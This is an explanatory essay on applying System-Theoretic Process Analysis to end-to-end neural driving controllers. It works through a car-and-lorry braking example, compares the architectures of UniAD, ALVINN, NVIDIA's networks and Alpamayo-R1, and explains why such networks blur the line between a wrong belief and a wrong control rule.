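# System-theoretic hazard analysis (STPA) of end-to-end learned controllers

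## The control loop in STPA and the example used throughout

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote the manual, the *STPA Handbook*. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, chemical plants, proton therapy machines and cruise control. In all of these, somebody designed the controller and can explain what each part is for. STPA is harder to apply to end-to-end learned controllers, such as a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, because they lack this property.

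STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep its behaviour within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between vehicles. A broken part can cause this, but so can parts that all work to specification and interact badly.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a standard example of an accident caused by unsafe interaction between components. As the lander's legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced a brief false touchdown signal. The software took the signal for a landing and, as its specification required, shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses the case to show why a search for failed components would have missed the problem, since no component had failed.

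The method has four steps.

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as injury or a wrecked vehicle, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. "The car is too close to an obstacle" qualifies. "The brake line has burst" does not, because it is a possible cause of a hazard.
2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws the system as controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback.
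3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action in the drawing, the analyst asks in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst works out what could cause each unsafe control action, and what could stop a safe one from taking effect.

Older material numbers the STPA steps differently. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2016 lecture slides, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, list the same sequence but number only the last two steps, so "Step 1" in a paper from that period can mean the search for unsafe control actions.

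### The loop and its parts

The diagram drawn in the second step consists of loops with the same form. The controlled process, such as a room whose temperature is regulated or a moving car, is at the bottom. Sensors measure the process and send their readings up to the controller as feedback. The controller chooses a control action, which travels down through actuators (a valve, a brake caliper) and changes the process. The sensors measure the change, and the loop repeats.

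The controller contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is what the controller believes about the state of the process and its surroundings, and the control algorithm is how it chooses an action given those beliefs. A thermostat's process model may hold little more than the current temperature and the target, and its algorithm switches on the heating when the temperature drops below the target. The Handbook uses the word "believes", which for a machine means only that some stored or computed value stands for a fact about the world. That value can be wrong, as it was when the lander's software held the value "on the ground" while the spacecraft was in the air.

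Leveson and Thomas include predictions of future states in the process model, so a driving system's estimate of where a cyclist will be in two seconds belongs there, although an automotive engineer might classify it separately. The boundary between the process model and the control algorithm has also changed over time. Leveson counted the control laws as part of the process model, along with the current state and the ways in which the process can change. The Handbook puts the rules for choosing an action in a separate box. Either division works for a thermostat, since anyone can open its program and point to both the process model and the rules.

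The control structure is a functional diagram in which an arrow means that one box can send information or commands to another, whether or not a wire connects them directly. The analyst usually starts with a coarse diagram and adds detail. Leveson and Thomas begin their aircraft example with a single wheel-braking subsystem, then add a brake control unit inside it, and then two controllers inside that unit, one for automatic braking and one for the hydraulics.

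The analyst zooms in by asking what each component is responsible for. The brake control unit, for example, must pulse the brakes in a skid. Its process model must therefore represent whether the aircraft is skidding, and the unit needs wheel speeds to determine that. The analyst starts from a job that a designer assigned to a particular component, works out what the process model must contain, and then identifies the feedback the design has to supply.

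### Unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it, and a hazard follows;
- the controller gives it, and a hazard follows;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, such as holding the brakes on. A command of the wrong strength or direction belongs to the second type. Leveson and Thomas hold that the four types are complete and that any further type is a subdivision of one of them.

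They also prescribe five parts for a written unsafe control action: the controller, the type, the control action, the context, and a link to the hazard. One of their examples, paraphrased, is that the automatic brake controller provides the Brake command during a normal takeoff, followed by the hazard's number in brackets. The context matters most, because braking is right after landing but dangerous during takeoff.

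The context of an unsafe control action must describe the true state of the world. "Provides the Brake command when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" breaks this rule because it includes a cause in the description of the behaviour, which ends the search for other causes. The rule is useful for a learned controller, whose beliefs may be unknown, because an analyst can complete the third step without knowing how the controller works internally. Each unsafe control action also converts directly into a constraint, in this case that the controller must not provide the Brake command during a normal takeoff.

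### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes, which the Handbook sorts by where in the loop they arise. The analyst asks why an unsafe control action would occur, and why a control action would not be executed or would be executed badly. Each question has two parts.

A controller may behave unsafely because its hardware fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model does not match reality.

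When feedback and information are inadequate, the controller lacks what it needs to form a correct process model. A sensor may have failed, a reading may arrive late, or the design may have no sensor for a relevant quantity.

A problem on the control path occurs when the controller issues the right command, but the command gets lost, arrives late, or reaches an actuator that responds badly or not at all.

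**Problems in the controlled process.** The actuator receives the command and carries it out, but the process does not respond as it should. For example, an aircraft may keep sliding on a wet runway even though its brakes are working.

Some sources use a coarser version of the scheme. Thomas includes only the two broad questions in his slides, with incorrect feedback among the answers to the first, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise reports two categories. Both agree with the fourfold version but leave out the subdivision.

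A wrong process model can fall into either of the first two classes, because the controller may have received bad feedback or misread good feedback. In Leveson and Thomas's example of misreading, the wheels can stop turning for a moment during anti-skid braking, so the speed signal correctly reads zero, and the brake controller concludes that the aircraft has stopped and withholds the brakes. Replacing the speed sensor would not help, because the fault is in how the controller interprets a momentary zero. Leveson and Thomas therefore tell analysts never to stop at "flawed process model" but to explain why the model was flawed, because the remedy depends on the reason.

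### Where a learned controller fits badly

An end-to-end learned model is a neural network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving output, either a planned trajectory or the steering and braking commands themselves. The engineers choose the network's general shape and the training data, and training sets the numerical weights that determine what it does. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) distinguish monolithic models, which are a single network throughout, from modular ones, which keep recognisable parts but train them jointly. They object that traditional STPA draws either kind as one black-box controller, which hides how the parts inside interact. The objection is fair to common practice but less so to STPA itself, which has always allowed an analyst to examine a controller in more detail. A monolithic network, however, has no clearly defined parts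 to examine. No designer made one region responsible for locating obstacles and another for deciding when to brake, so the analyst has no starting point for tracing responsibilities to process models and feedback, and may be unable to say which of the two tasks went wrong. Leveson insists that any controller, human or automated, needs a model of the process it controls. From this an analyst can work out what information a safe driving network must use, but not where the network holds that information, or whether it holds it at all.

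Human controllers are opaque too, and STPA has always included them. But a pilot has a training record and written procedures, and can answer questions afterwards.

### The car and the lorry

The example used throughout is a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight, dry road, with a lorry standing still in its lane. A single network drives the car. Its inputs are camera images and the car's speed, and its outputs include a Brake command. Many real networks output a trajectory and leave the pedals to a small conventional controller, but here the network issues the Brake command itself so that the control diagram has one fewer box. The car can brake at 6 m/s², and the system delay, from the network issuing the command to the brakes taking full hold, is 0.5 s. These figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and to keep the arithmetic easy.

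The distance the car needs once it is braking is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 33.3\ \text{m}.$$

During the delay the car covers another 20 × 0.5 = 10 m at full speed. The network must therefore issue the command before the gap to the lorry falls below 43.3 m. This limit includes no safety margin, since a command at exactly 43.3 m stops the car with its bumper against the lorry.

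Lateness is expensive. If the command comes at a gap *d* below 43.3 m (but above 10 m, so that the brakes have some effect), the car hits the lorry at

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - 10)}.$$

If a braking command due at 33.3 m comes half a second late, the impact speed is about 11 m/s (39 km/h). A full second's delay raises it to 15.5 m/s.

With the hazard H-1, "the car does not keep a safe distance from obstacles", the unsafe control action in the Handbook's form is:

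> **UCA-1:** The driving network provides the Brake command too late (after the gap has fallen below 43.3 m) while the car is approaching a stationary lorry in its lane at 20 m/s. [H-1]

The controller, type, action, context and hazard are all there, and the network's opinion of the lorry is not. The same command can be unsafe in other ways:

| Type | Unsafe control action for the Brake command |
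|---|---|
| Not given | The network does not provide it while the car is approaching a stationary lorry in its lane |
| Given | The network provides it at full strength on a clear road with another car close behind; or provides it at only 4 m/s² with 43.3 m left to the lorry |
| Mistimed | UCA-1 |
| Wrong duration | The network stops providing it while the car is still moving towards the lorry |

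With the weak braking in the second row, the car hits the lorry at about 11.5 m/s, which is slightly worse than braking fully half a second late.

All four classes of loss scenario can produce a collision here. If the camera images show the lorry plainly and the network still brakes late, the scenario is one of unsafe controller behaviour. Either the process model was wrong, perhaps because the network mistook the lorry for a sign above the road, or the model was right and the control algorithm waited too long.

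Now suppose low sun washes out the image until the gap is 40 m, a case of inadequate feedback. Even if the network then reacts instantly, the gap is 3.3 m too short and the car strikes the lorry at 6.3 m/s.

On the control path, the network might issue the command in time, at 50 m, but the message might take a second longer than usual to reach the brakes. The car then has only 20 m left to brake and collides at 12.6 m/s, even though the network met its constraint.

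In the last class, the command again comes at 50 m and everything on the control path works, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 60 m to stop. As the loop is drawn, the problem lies in the controlled process. If the analyst had included "on a wet road" in the context, a command at 50 m would itself be an unsafe control action, because the threshold would be 60 m instead of 43.3 m. The analyst would then have to ask whether the network had any feedback about grip.

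## Finding out what the network has taken over

Before drawing the control loop of a real car, the analyst has to find out which jobs the network does, and cannot tell this from the label "end-to-end" alone. In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Is End-to-end the Endgame for Level 4 Autonomy?* (2025), John Li of the consultancy IDTechEx uses the label for systems that output steering, acceleration and braking commands, but researchers also apply it to networks that output only a planned path.

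Most of the control structure diagram depends on a few facts about the network. Its inputs determine the feedback arrows, and its outputs determine the control actions. The analyst also needs to know whether the network produces intermediate outputs that a person can inspect, such as a list of detected vehicles, and whether it retains information from one camera frame to the next, since a single picture of a lorry does not show whether the lorry is moving.

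During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, then works backwards through the network to compute how to change each weight to reduce the error. Engineers call this backward signal the gradient. If it passes from the planning part into the perception part, errors in the planned path change what the perception part computes. An internal value labelled "distance" can then drift from the actual distance towards whatever value reduces the planning error.

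### The modular pipeline

In a modular pipeline, separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its results to the next in an agreed format. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), an article on General Motors' engineering site, describes this split and how it lets engineers inspect and test each stage on its own. The inputs are usually camera, radar and lidar (laser range-finding) data, often with a detailed map. Perception turns them into objects with positions, sizes and speeds, and a tracker gives each object an identity that lasts from frame to frame. In the example, the planner would receive something like "lorry, own lane, gap 60 m, speed 0". The control stage turns the plan into steering and pedal commands.

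The resulting control structure is close to the one the *STPA Handbook* assumes. The planner is the controller, its process model is the object list plus the forecasts, and the perception programs lie on the feedback path between the sensors and the planner. If the car brakes late, an engineer can search the log for the moment the lorry entered the list. The individual stages may be neural networks that nobody can interpret, but an engineer can still check an output such as "gap 60 m" by measuring the distance.

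Engineers train each learned stage of a modular pipeline towards its own target, so no gradient passes from one stage to the next. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) says that training the stages separately loses information and lets errors accumulate from stage to stage. For example, a detector that passes on only a bounding box discards anything the box format has no field for, such as a lorry's flashing hazard lights.

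Some developers share one image-processing network among the tasks and attach a separate output part, called a head, for each. This can mislead an analyst, because the head that draws vehicles on the dashboard screen may have no connection to the head that plans the path. If so, a lorry on the screen is no evidence that the planner has any information about it.

### The modular end-to-end model

Hu and colleagues' UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving) is the standard example of a network with recognisable parts that are trained together. Its paper won the best-paper award at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2023. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats UniAD as a turning point because it organised detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan.

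Its input is a sequence of images from several cameras, plus a navigation command (turn left, turn right or keep forward). The network works through them in stages:

1. An encoder converts the images into a grid of learned numbers that represents the scene from above.
2. TrackFormer detects and follows other road users, while MapFormer marks out lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area.
3. MotionFormer forecasts several possible paths for each road user.
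4. OccFormer predicts which patches of ground will be occupied, and by whom.
5. A planner produces waypoints, the positions the car should pass through.

The stages communicate through what Hu and colleagues call queries, each a list of learned numbers that represents one object or one piece of road. Engineers can decode the lorry's query into a box, but the next stage receives the query itself, which may contain information that the box lacks. Queries also serve as the network's memory, because it carries a tracked vehicle's query from frame to frame and drops it only after the vehicle has gone untracked for a set period. A lorry briefly hidden by glare can therefore remain in the process model.

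Hu and colleagues trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then trained everything together for twenty. Gradients therefore cross every interface, although each stage also keeps its own training target. The intermediate stages improved planning in their tests. The average collision rate of the planned paths was 0.77% without the intermediate tasks and 0.43% for the full network. A version with a shared encoder and separate heads did worst, at 0.94%.

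*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that those figures come only from open-loop evaluation, in which a program compared UniAD's plans with recordings of human driving and no car acted on a plan. The results therefore cannot show what happens in the closed control loop that STPA analyzes, where a slightly late plan changes the next image.

UniAD can't be drawn accurately as a pipeline, with one arrow from each stage to the next, because of two features of its design.

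The planner takes information directly from the overhead grid as well as from the earlier stages, so the control structure needs an arrow that bypasses tracking. Hu and colleagues report a case in which tracking missed objects and the planned path was still reasonable. An analyst working from the single-arrow drawing would have written that a missed lorry leads to a collision, which would sometimes have been wrong. Their failure cases also closely resemble the example here, since they occurred mainly in rare situations such as those with large trucks and trailers.

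After the network has finished, a conventional optimisation program adjusts the waypoints, pulling them towards the network's plan and pushing them away from ground that OccFormer has marked as occupied. It runs only when the system is in use, not during training. At three seconds ahead, it cut collisions from 1.39% to 1.05% but moved the path slightly further from the human driver's (1.81 m instead of 1.76 m). The optimiser belongs in the drawing as a small, separate controller, but its process model comes from the network. If OccFormer misses a lorry, the optimiser won't push the waypoints away from it.

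The length of the plan also matters. Hu and colleagues evaluated three seconds of waypoints. The car in the lorry example needs 3.3 s of full braking to stop, so even a plan that brakes fully from the start ends with the car still moving at 2 m/s. The analyst therefore cannot establish from any single plan that the car will stop short of the lorry, and has to consider a series of plans.

### The monolithic model

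Networks without specified internal parts are much older than UniAD. *ALVINN: An Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarse laser range image. Twenty-nine hidden units connected these to 45 output units, each representing a different turning curvature. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images, and it then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods.

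ALVINN's process model carried only one value over from each image to the next. An extra output unit indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the system fed that value back in with the next image.

Two of Pomerleau's observations should make an analyst cautious. He replaced the laser input with a constant picture of an obstacle-free scene, and the driving did not get noticeably worse. A control diagram would correctly have shown feedback from the laser to the controller, but the network hardly depended on it on that road. He also found that the training pictures changed the network's internal organisation. When all the roads had the same width, typical hidden units responded to whole roads at particular positions, but when the widths varied, a typical unit responded to a single road edge. The inputs, outputs and wiring were the same in both cases, so a description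 of the inside of one trained network may not fit the next.

NVIDIA returned to the idea with far more data. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network on driving drawn from a pool of about 72 hours. The network had no memory and received one frame at a time from a single front camera. It output only the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road. A lorry 50 metres ahead looks much the same in one frame whether it is parked or moving at 20 m/s, so the network's process model could not have included the closing speed, except through indirect clues such as hazard lights.

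The network also could not brake, because its only output was steering, and its training data contained only lane-following. In the lorry example, the Brake command would have to come from another controller, presumably the person in the driving seat, and the drawing would need a box for that person. The headline result was that the car steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as Bojarski and colleagues assumed in simulation, 98% means one takeover every five minutes.

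Bojarski and colleagues designed the early layers to extract features and the later ones to act as a steering controller, but acknowledged that end-to-end training left no "clean break" between the two. They saw this as an advantage, arguing that intermediate targets such as lane detection are chosen because people can interpret them easily, which does not guarantee the best driving. But an analyst needs those targets to tell a wrong process model from a wrong control algorithm.

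A monolithic network can output either a path or a steering command, and Agarwal's definition of pure end-to-end driving covers both. In either case, the control structure has one controller box with nothing specified inside it.

### Models that also write out their reasoning

A vision-language-action model adds driving output to a network that already handles images and text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a well-documented example. It takes images from several cameras at several moments, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It first writes a short passage of reasoning that links a driving decision to its causes, then produces a path of 64 points a tenth of a second apart. The model represents the path as accelerations and curvatures, which a standard formula converts into positions. Its memory is the window of past images and motion that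 the car supplies with each request.

Images lose detail when they are converted to tokens, the units that the language part processes. In the default set-up, a 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens, so each token represents a 28-by-28-pixel square. The network also adds a delay, which NVIDIA measured at 99 milliseconds from input to output. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in that time. If the half-second delay in the lorry example starts only after the network has finished, the last safe image is the one taken at 45.3 m instead of 43.3 m.

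The reasoning text is an intermediate output that anyone can read, so it is an attractive way to inspect the process model. However, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that generates the path draws on all of the language part's stored internal values, which cover images, past motion and instructions as well as the reasoning. The lorry can therefore affect the path through a route that bypasses the text, and experiments are needed to find out whether the text drives the decision. The architecture also does not force the model's reasoning and actions to agree, so NVIDIA trained for agreement using reinforcement learning, that is, with rewards.

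The labels behind the model's reasoning are worth checking against the hazard list. NVIDIA's annotators chose from a fixed set of driving decisions for the training examples. "Lead obstacle following" applies to a vehicle moving in the same stream of traffic, "stop for static constraints" covers stop lines, red lights and similar control points, and "yield" means conceding priority to others. A broken-down lorry in the lane does not clearly fit any of these. The model may still write a sensible sentence about one, since the list of causes is open-ended and includes stopped objects. But an analyst would want to see how the annotators labelled such scenes.

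*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes separate training losses for the reasoning and the path generator. Separate losses do not establish whether gradients cross the boundary between the two parts. In either case, planning has shaped the language part's weights, because that part also learns to predict the path in a coarser form.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) traces the released code and shows that the program can generate several reasoning passages, each with a matching path. A diagram of the network alone would not show this. If the program generates more than one path, something has to choose between them, and that choice is part of the control algorithm wherever it happens.

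The table sets the four designs side by side, with NVIDIA's 2016 network standing for the monolithic type.

| | Modular pipeline | UniAD | NVIDIA, 2016 | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Sensor data, often a map | Image sequence, turn command | One camera frame | Images over time, own motion, optional text |
| Leaves | Steering and pedal commands | Waypoints | Steering curvature | Reasoning text; path as acceleration and curvature |
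| Memory | Tracked objects | Queries carried between frames | None | Window of past inputs |
| Intermediate outputs | Objects, forecasts, plan | Tracks, map, forecasts, occupancy | None specified | Reasoning text |
| Gradients across interfaces | No | Yes | No interfaces | Not settled by the two losses |

### What stays outside the network

In all these designs the network replaces only part of the control loop. In the highway system that Kou and colleagues analysed, a separate module combines camera, lidar, radar, map and motion data before passing them to the learned model, which sends its commands to separate steering and braking actuators. Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, call NVIDIA's steering network part of "a complete software stack". *Alpamayo-R1* notes that low-level controllers downstream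 typically smooth the path before the car follows it.

If the network outputs a path, UCA-1 no longer fits, because the network never issues a Brake command. Its unsafe control action becomes "provides a path that keeps the car at 20 m/s after the gap has fallen below 43.3 m". The path-following controller gets its own row, for braking too late when the path specified braking in time. Smoothing is one plausible cause. If it delayed full braking by a quarter of a second, the car would need another 5 m to stop, and would hit the lorry even if the path had left just enough room.

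Many systems also surround the network with hand-written checks. Li, a consultant writing in July 2025, doubts that any company runs a purely learned system. He expects that even those who claim one keep conventional algorithms for jobs such as locating the car on a map and choosing a route. He gives no system-by-system evidence, but the published designs are consistent with his view. UniAD has its optimiser, and Agarwal describes rules that act on the finished path.

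### What the companies say they run

Most public information about commercial systems comes from the companies that sell them, so an analyst should treat it as a starting hypothesis.

GM gives one of the more specific accounts of its architecture, which Agarwal, its director of onboard autonomy, calls "compound AI". Shared encoders process the sensor data, and decoders turn the result into tracks and maps that people can read. The part that generates the path receives those tracks and maps together with the encoders' raw internal values. "Guardrails" then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Gradients run from the path back into the shared encoders. The design resembles UniAD in outline, including the bypass that lets the path generator respond to something the decoders have missed. If the guardrails rely on the decoded tracks alone, they will also miss a lorry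 that is absent from those tracks.

Agarwal says this design makes validation simpler and accidents easier to trace to a cause, but he gives no test results and names no car that runs it. He also says GM will create every product, from basic driver assistance upwards, by configuring one general system for cost and capability. The analyst therefore needs a description of the product as configured.

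NVIDIA has published the most. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 25% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation than a version that outputs only paths, and it also reports road tests in a city. NVIDIA ran all of these tests itself. Outsiders can check the program's structure because the company released its inference code, the code that runs the trained model, but they cannot learn from it what a particular carmaker has installed.

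Some of NVIDIA's safety engineers have also published a reference design for analysis in *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025). They assembled it from research models and list what enters and leaves each component. In their design the path planner works from internal features, while a separate decoder turns the same kind of features into realistic video of the predicted scene. A phantom pedestrian in the video could therefore come from the decoder alone and have no effect on the planner. They also warn that developers may store a network's numbers at lower precision so that it fits the car's computer, and that the network can then lose details such as road edges in unusual light. The car is then running a different controller from the published one.

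Li's July 2025 article is a second-hand source on Waymo and Wayve. It reports that Waymo's commercial fleet ran a modular system and that the company was developing an end-to-end one, which, to IDTechEx's knowledge, it had not deployed commercially. Wayve was pursuing an end-to-end model. In 2023, Hu and colleagues listed Tesla among companies whose systems use a shared encoder with a separate head for each task, but they relied on material from 2022, which is a poor guide to what Tesla's cars run in 2026.

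### Questions for the developer

Pitale and colleagues' analysis requires visibility into the architecture, and so does STPA if the control structure diagram is to show the network as more than one box. The analyst's questions should be about the exact software version that will be on the road.

1. Which signals enter the network, at what resolution and rate, and has another program already combined or filtered them? Is the car's own speed among them?
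2. What leaves the network: steering and pedal commands, or a path? If it is a path, how many seconds does it cover, and what turns it into brake pressure?
3. What does the network carry over from earlier frames, and when does it discard it?
4. Which intermediate outputs exist in the car, as opposed to in training only? Does the planning part receive them, and what else does it receive?
5. Which training losses adjusted which parts of the network, and where did the engineers stop the gradients?
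6. If the network proposes several paths, what picks one?
7. Which hand-written rules can change, veto or replace the output, and do they have any source of information that does not pass through the network?
8. Who or what else can brake the car, and can that controller override the network or be overridden by it?
9. Is the version in the car smaller, compressed or retrained compared with the one the developer tested and described?

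## Which causes can no longer be told apart

The *STPA Handbook* sorts the causes of unsafe control actions on the assumption that sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting can each go wrong separately. That assumption partly fails for an end-to-end network. An engineer can still identify sensor faults, actuator faults and disturbances in the controlled process one at a time, because they lie outside the network. But the engineer can no longer tell whether the cause was a misreading of the feedback, a wrong process model or an inadequate control algorithm.

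### The causes that stay separate

Suppose the car brakes late for the lorry and has recorded its camera images, the network's commands, the brake pressure and its own deceleration. If low sun washed out the view, the images show it, and a person or a separate detection program can use them to find when the lorry first became visible. Engineers can also check for the other feedback problems that Leveson and Thomas list, such as a lost signal or a missing sensor, without knowing anything about the network's internals.

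The other end of the loop works the same way. A command without matching brake pressure points to the control path. Full pressure with a deceleration of only 4 m/s² points to the road or the tyres.

Some controller faults can also still be identified. Leveson and Thomas count processing delays as a flaw in the control algorithm, but an engineer can measure a network's delay from when an image enters to when the command leaves. To check the computer that runs the network, the engineer can replay the recorded images through the same network on a working computer and compare the commands.

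| Cause of a late or missing stop | How engineers can recognise it | Still distinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faulty, blocked or unsuitable | Recorded images against the actual scene | Yes |
| Unsafe input from another controller | Log of the commands the network received | Yes |
| Computer failure or processing delay | Replay on other hardware; time stamps | Yes |
| Good feedback misread | No specified signal to inspect | No |
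| Wrong process model despite good feedback | No specified signal to inspect | No |
| Inadequate control algorithm | No specified signal to inspect | No |
| Command lost, late or badly executed | Command against brake pressure | Yes |
| Car responds badly to the brakes | Brake pressure against deceleration | Yes |

How many causes can still be told apart depends on where the network begins. In the highway system that Kou and colleagues describe, a separate module combines the sensor data. They list several reasons why it might handle conflicting sensors badly: it may always favour one source, a sensor may be out of calibration, or the method may not adapt to changing conditions. An engineer can check each of these at the module's output. If the network took in the raw signals and resolved the conflicts itself, the same flaws would be inside the network, and an engineer could no longer tell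 them apart.

The control structure diagram also limits which questions an analyst can ask. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to feedback as well as to commands, so a late or missing reading gets its own entry. An analyst can do this for the arrow from the camera to the network, but not for feedback from perception to planning, because a monolithic network has no such arrow in the diagram.

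### Why behaviour does not reveal the split

A modular controller turns the sensor input *y* into an estimate *f(y)*, such as the gap to the lorry in metres, and then turns the estimate into an action *g(f(y))*. An end-to-end network gives the engineer only the policy π, which assigns an action to every input:

$$\pi(y) = g(f(y)).$$

Now take any operation *T* that can be undone, such as multiplying by 1.5. A second controller could apply *T* to the estimate and then use a rule that starts by undoing *T*. In the notation below, ∘ means that the function on the right acts first:

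$$(g \circ T^{-1})\big((T \circ f)(y)\big) = g\big(T^{-1}(T(f(y)))\big) = g(f(y)) = \pi(y).$$

The two controllers have different estimates and different rules but always issue the same command. *T* has to be reversible because the second rule must recover the original estimate. If *T* turned both 40 m and 60 m into the same number, no rule could then issue different commands for them.

The equality holds for every possible input, so an engineer who had tested the network on every image a camera could produce would still not know which pair it contained.

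A modular pipeline avoids this problem because its interface has a specification. If the perception program must report the gap in metres and reports 60 when a tape measure gives 40, perception is wrong. The specification rules out every *T* except the one that leaves the numbers unchanged. A monolithic network has no specification of what its internal numbers mean.

### Two accounts of one late stop

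If the network from the lorry example, driving at 20 m/s, issues the Brake command when the gap is 28.9 m instead of 43.3 m, there are at least two possible explanations.

**Misjudged gap.** The network overestimates every gap by half. Its rule is correct, and it brakes when it believes 43.3 m remain.

**Late rule.** The network estimates every gap correctly, but its rule is to brake at 28.9 m.

The accounts differ by exactly the operation described above, with *T* as multiplication by 1.5.

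| True gap | Believed gap, misjudged-gap account | Believed gap, late-rule account | Command on both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 90 m | 60 m | None |
| 43.3 m | 65 m | 43.3 m | None |
| 40 m | 60 m | 40 m | None |
| 28.9 m | 43.3 m | 28.9 m | Brake |

Under both explanations, the network is still not braking at 40 m, when a collision is already certain. The braking command comes 0.72 s late, and the car hits the lorry at about 13 m/s (47 km/h). UCA-1 describes the event correctly in both cases because it refers only to the true gap.

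A footnote in the Handbook treats the tuning constants of a conventional controller as beliefs about how the controlled process behaves. This suggests a third explanation for "brake at 28.9 m", in which the gap and the formula are correct but the belief about the brakes is wrong. The stopping formula gives 28.9 m if the assumed deceleration is 10.6 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². The late rule may therefore be a flaw in the process model, and the boundary between belief and rule is partly a matter of convention even for hand-written controllers.

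Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the cause, judging by work on a related problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, and argue that preferring simpler explanations does not help. An agent that competently pursues a reward behaves identically to one that pursues the opposite reward with an exactly reversed planner, and the two are about equally simple to describe.

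Armstrong and Mindermann write about preferences rather than perception, and their notion of simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, but the problem has the same structure. "Overestimates by half, brakes at 43.3 m" and "estimates correctly, brakes at 28.9 m" are about equally short, so simplicity does not favour either. They also find that some of the simplest descriptions are useless, because in them the planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The equivalent for the car is a network whose "estimate" is the raw image and whose "rule" is everything else. This description fits the behaviour perfectly but does not explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation cannot supply.

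### Why the difference matters for repairs

Even when two explanations predict the same behaviour, engineers who want to change it need to know which is right, because each calls for a different change. If the controller misjudges the gap, it needs training images with measured distances, or a sensor that measures range directly. If its rule makes it brake too late, it needs examples, or a training reward, that favour earlier braking. If its estimate of the car's braking ability is wrong, it needs data on how quickly this car stops.

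Suppose the network does overestimate gaps, but the engineers change only its braking rule. It now brakes when it estimates the gap at 65 m, which is really 43.3 m, and stops in time for the lorry. But its estimates are still wrong, so if it tries to stop 3 m behind a queue, it stops 2 m behind it. If the engineers make both repairs to be safe, the network estimates the gap correctly and brakes at 65 m, 21.7 m earlier than necessary. Full braking that early is an unsafe control action if another car is close behind.

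A monolithic network has no threshold that an engineer can raise. Engineers retrain it instead, which may change the estimate and the rule together. This somewhat weakens the case for distinguishing between the two, and some authors look for causes elsewhere. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) survey 31 papers and argue that information about failures in operation is normally enough to find root causes in conventional systems but not in learned ones. In a learned system, the root cause may lie in the data, the training process or the network's architecture.

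In one case study, a learned emergency brake uses a network to estimate the future reward of each available action, and the program usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The analysis traces a missing brake signal to causes such as an incomplete reward function or an early layer that samples the input too coarsely. These causes are often easier to act on than "wrong belief". But the estimated reward for braking combines the distance to the obstacle with the severity of a collision. If this estimate is too low, either part could be responsible, and the system has no other visible internal quantity to tell them apart.

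Kou and colleagues likewise trace missed debris on the road to too few examples, poor annotation and an unsuitable architecture. An engineer can check some of these causes directly, for instance by counting the stationary lorries in the training set. Choosing what to check first still depends on guessing whether the controller misjudged the gap or learned to brake late. Wrong distance labels would naturally lead it to misjudge the gap, while recordings of drivers who brake late would naturally teach it to do the same.

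### What would separate the accounts

The clearest behavioural evidence would be a second decision that uses the same distance. Suppose the developers intended the network to release the accelerator when 90 m remain. If it estimates a 60 m gap as 90 m, it will release at 60 m. If only its braking rule is late, it will release at 90 m.

This evidence is not proof. The network may use different image features for the two decisions rather than a single distance estimate. Even if it has a single estimate, a release at 60 m could mean that both rules are late, perhaps because the network learned from people who did everything late. The test works only if the analyst assumes that the accelerator rule is the intended one, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that observers cannot avoid assumptions of this kind.

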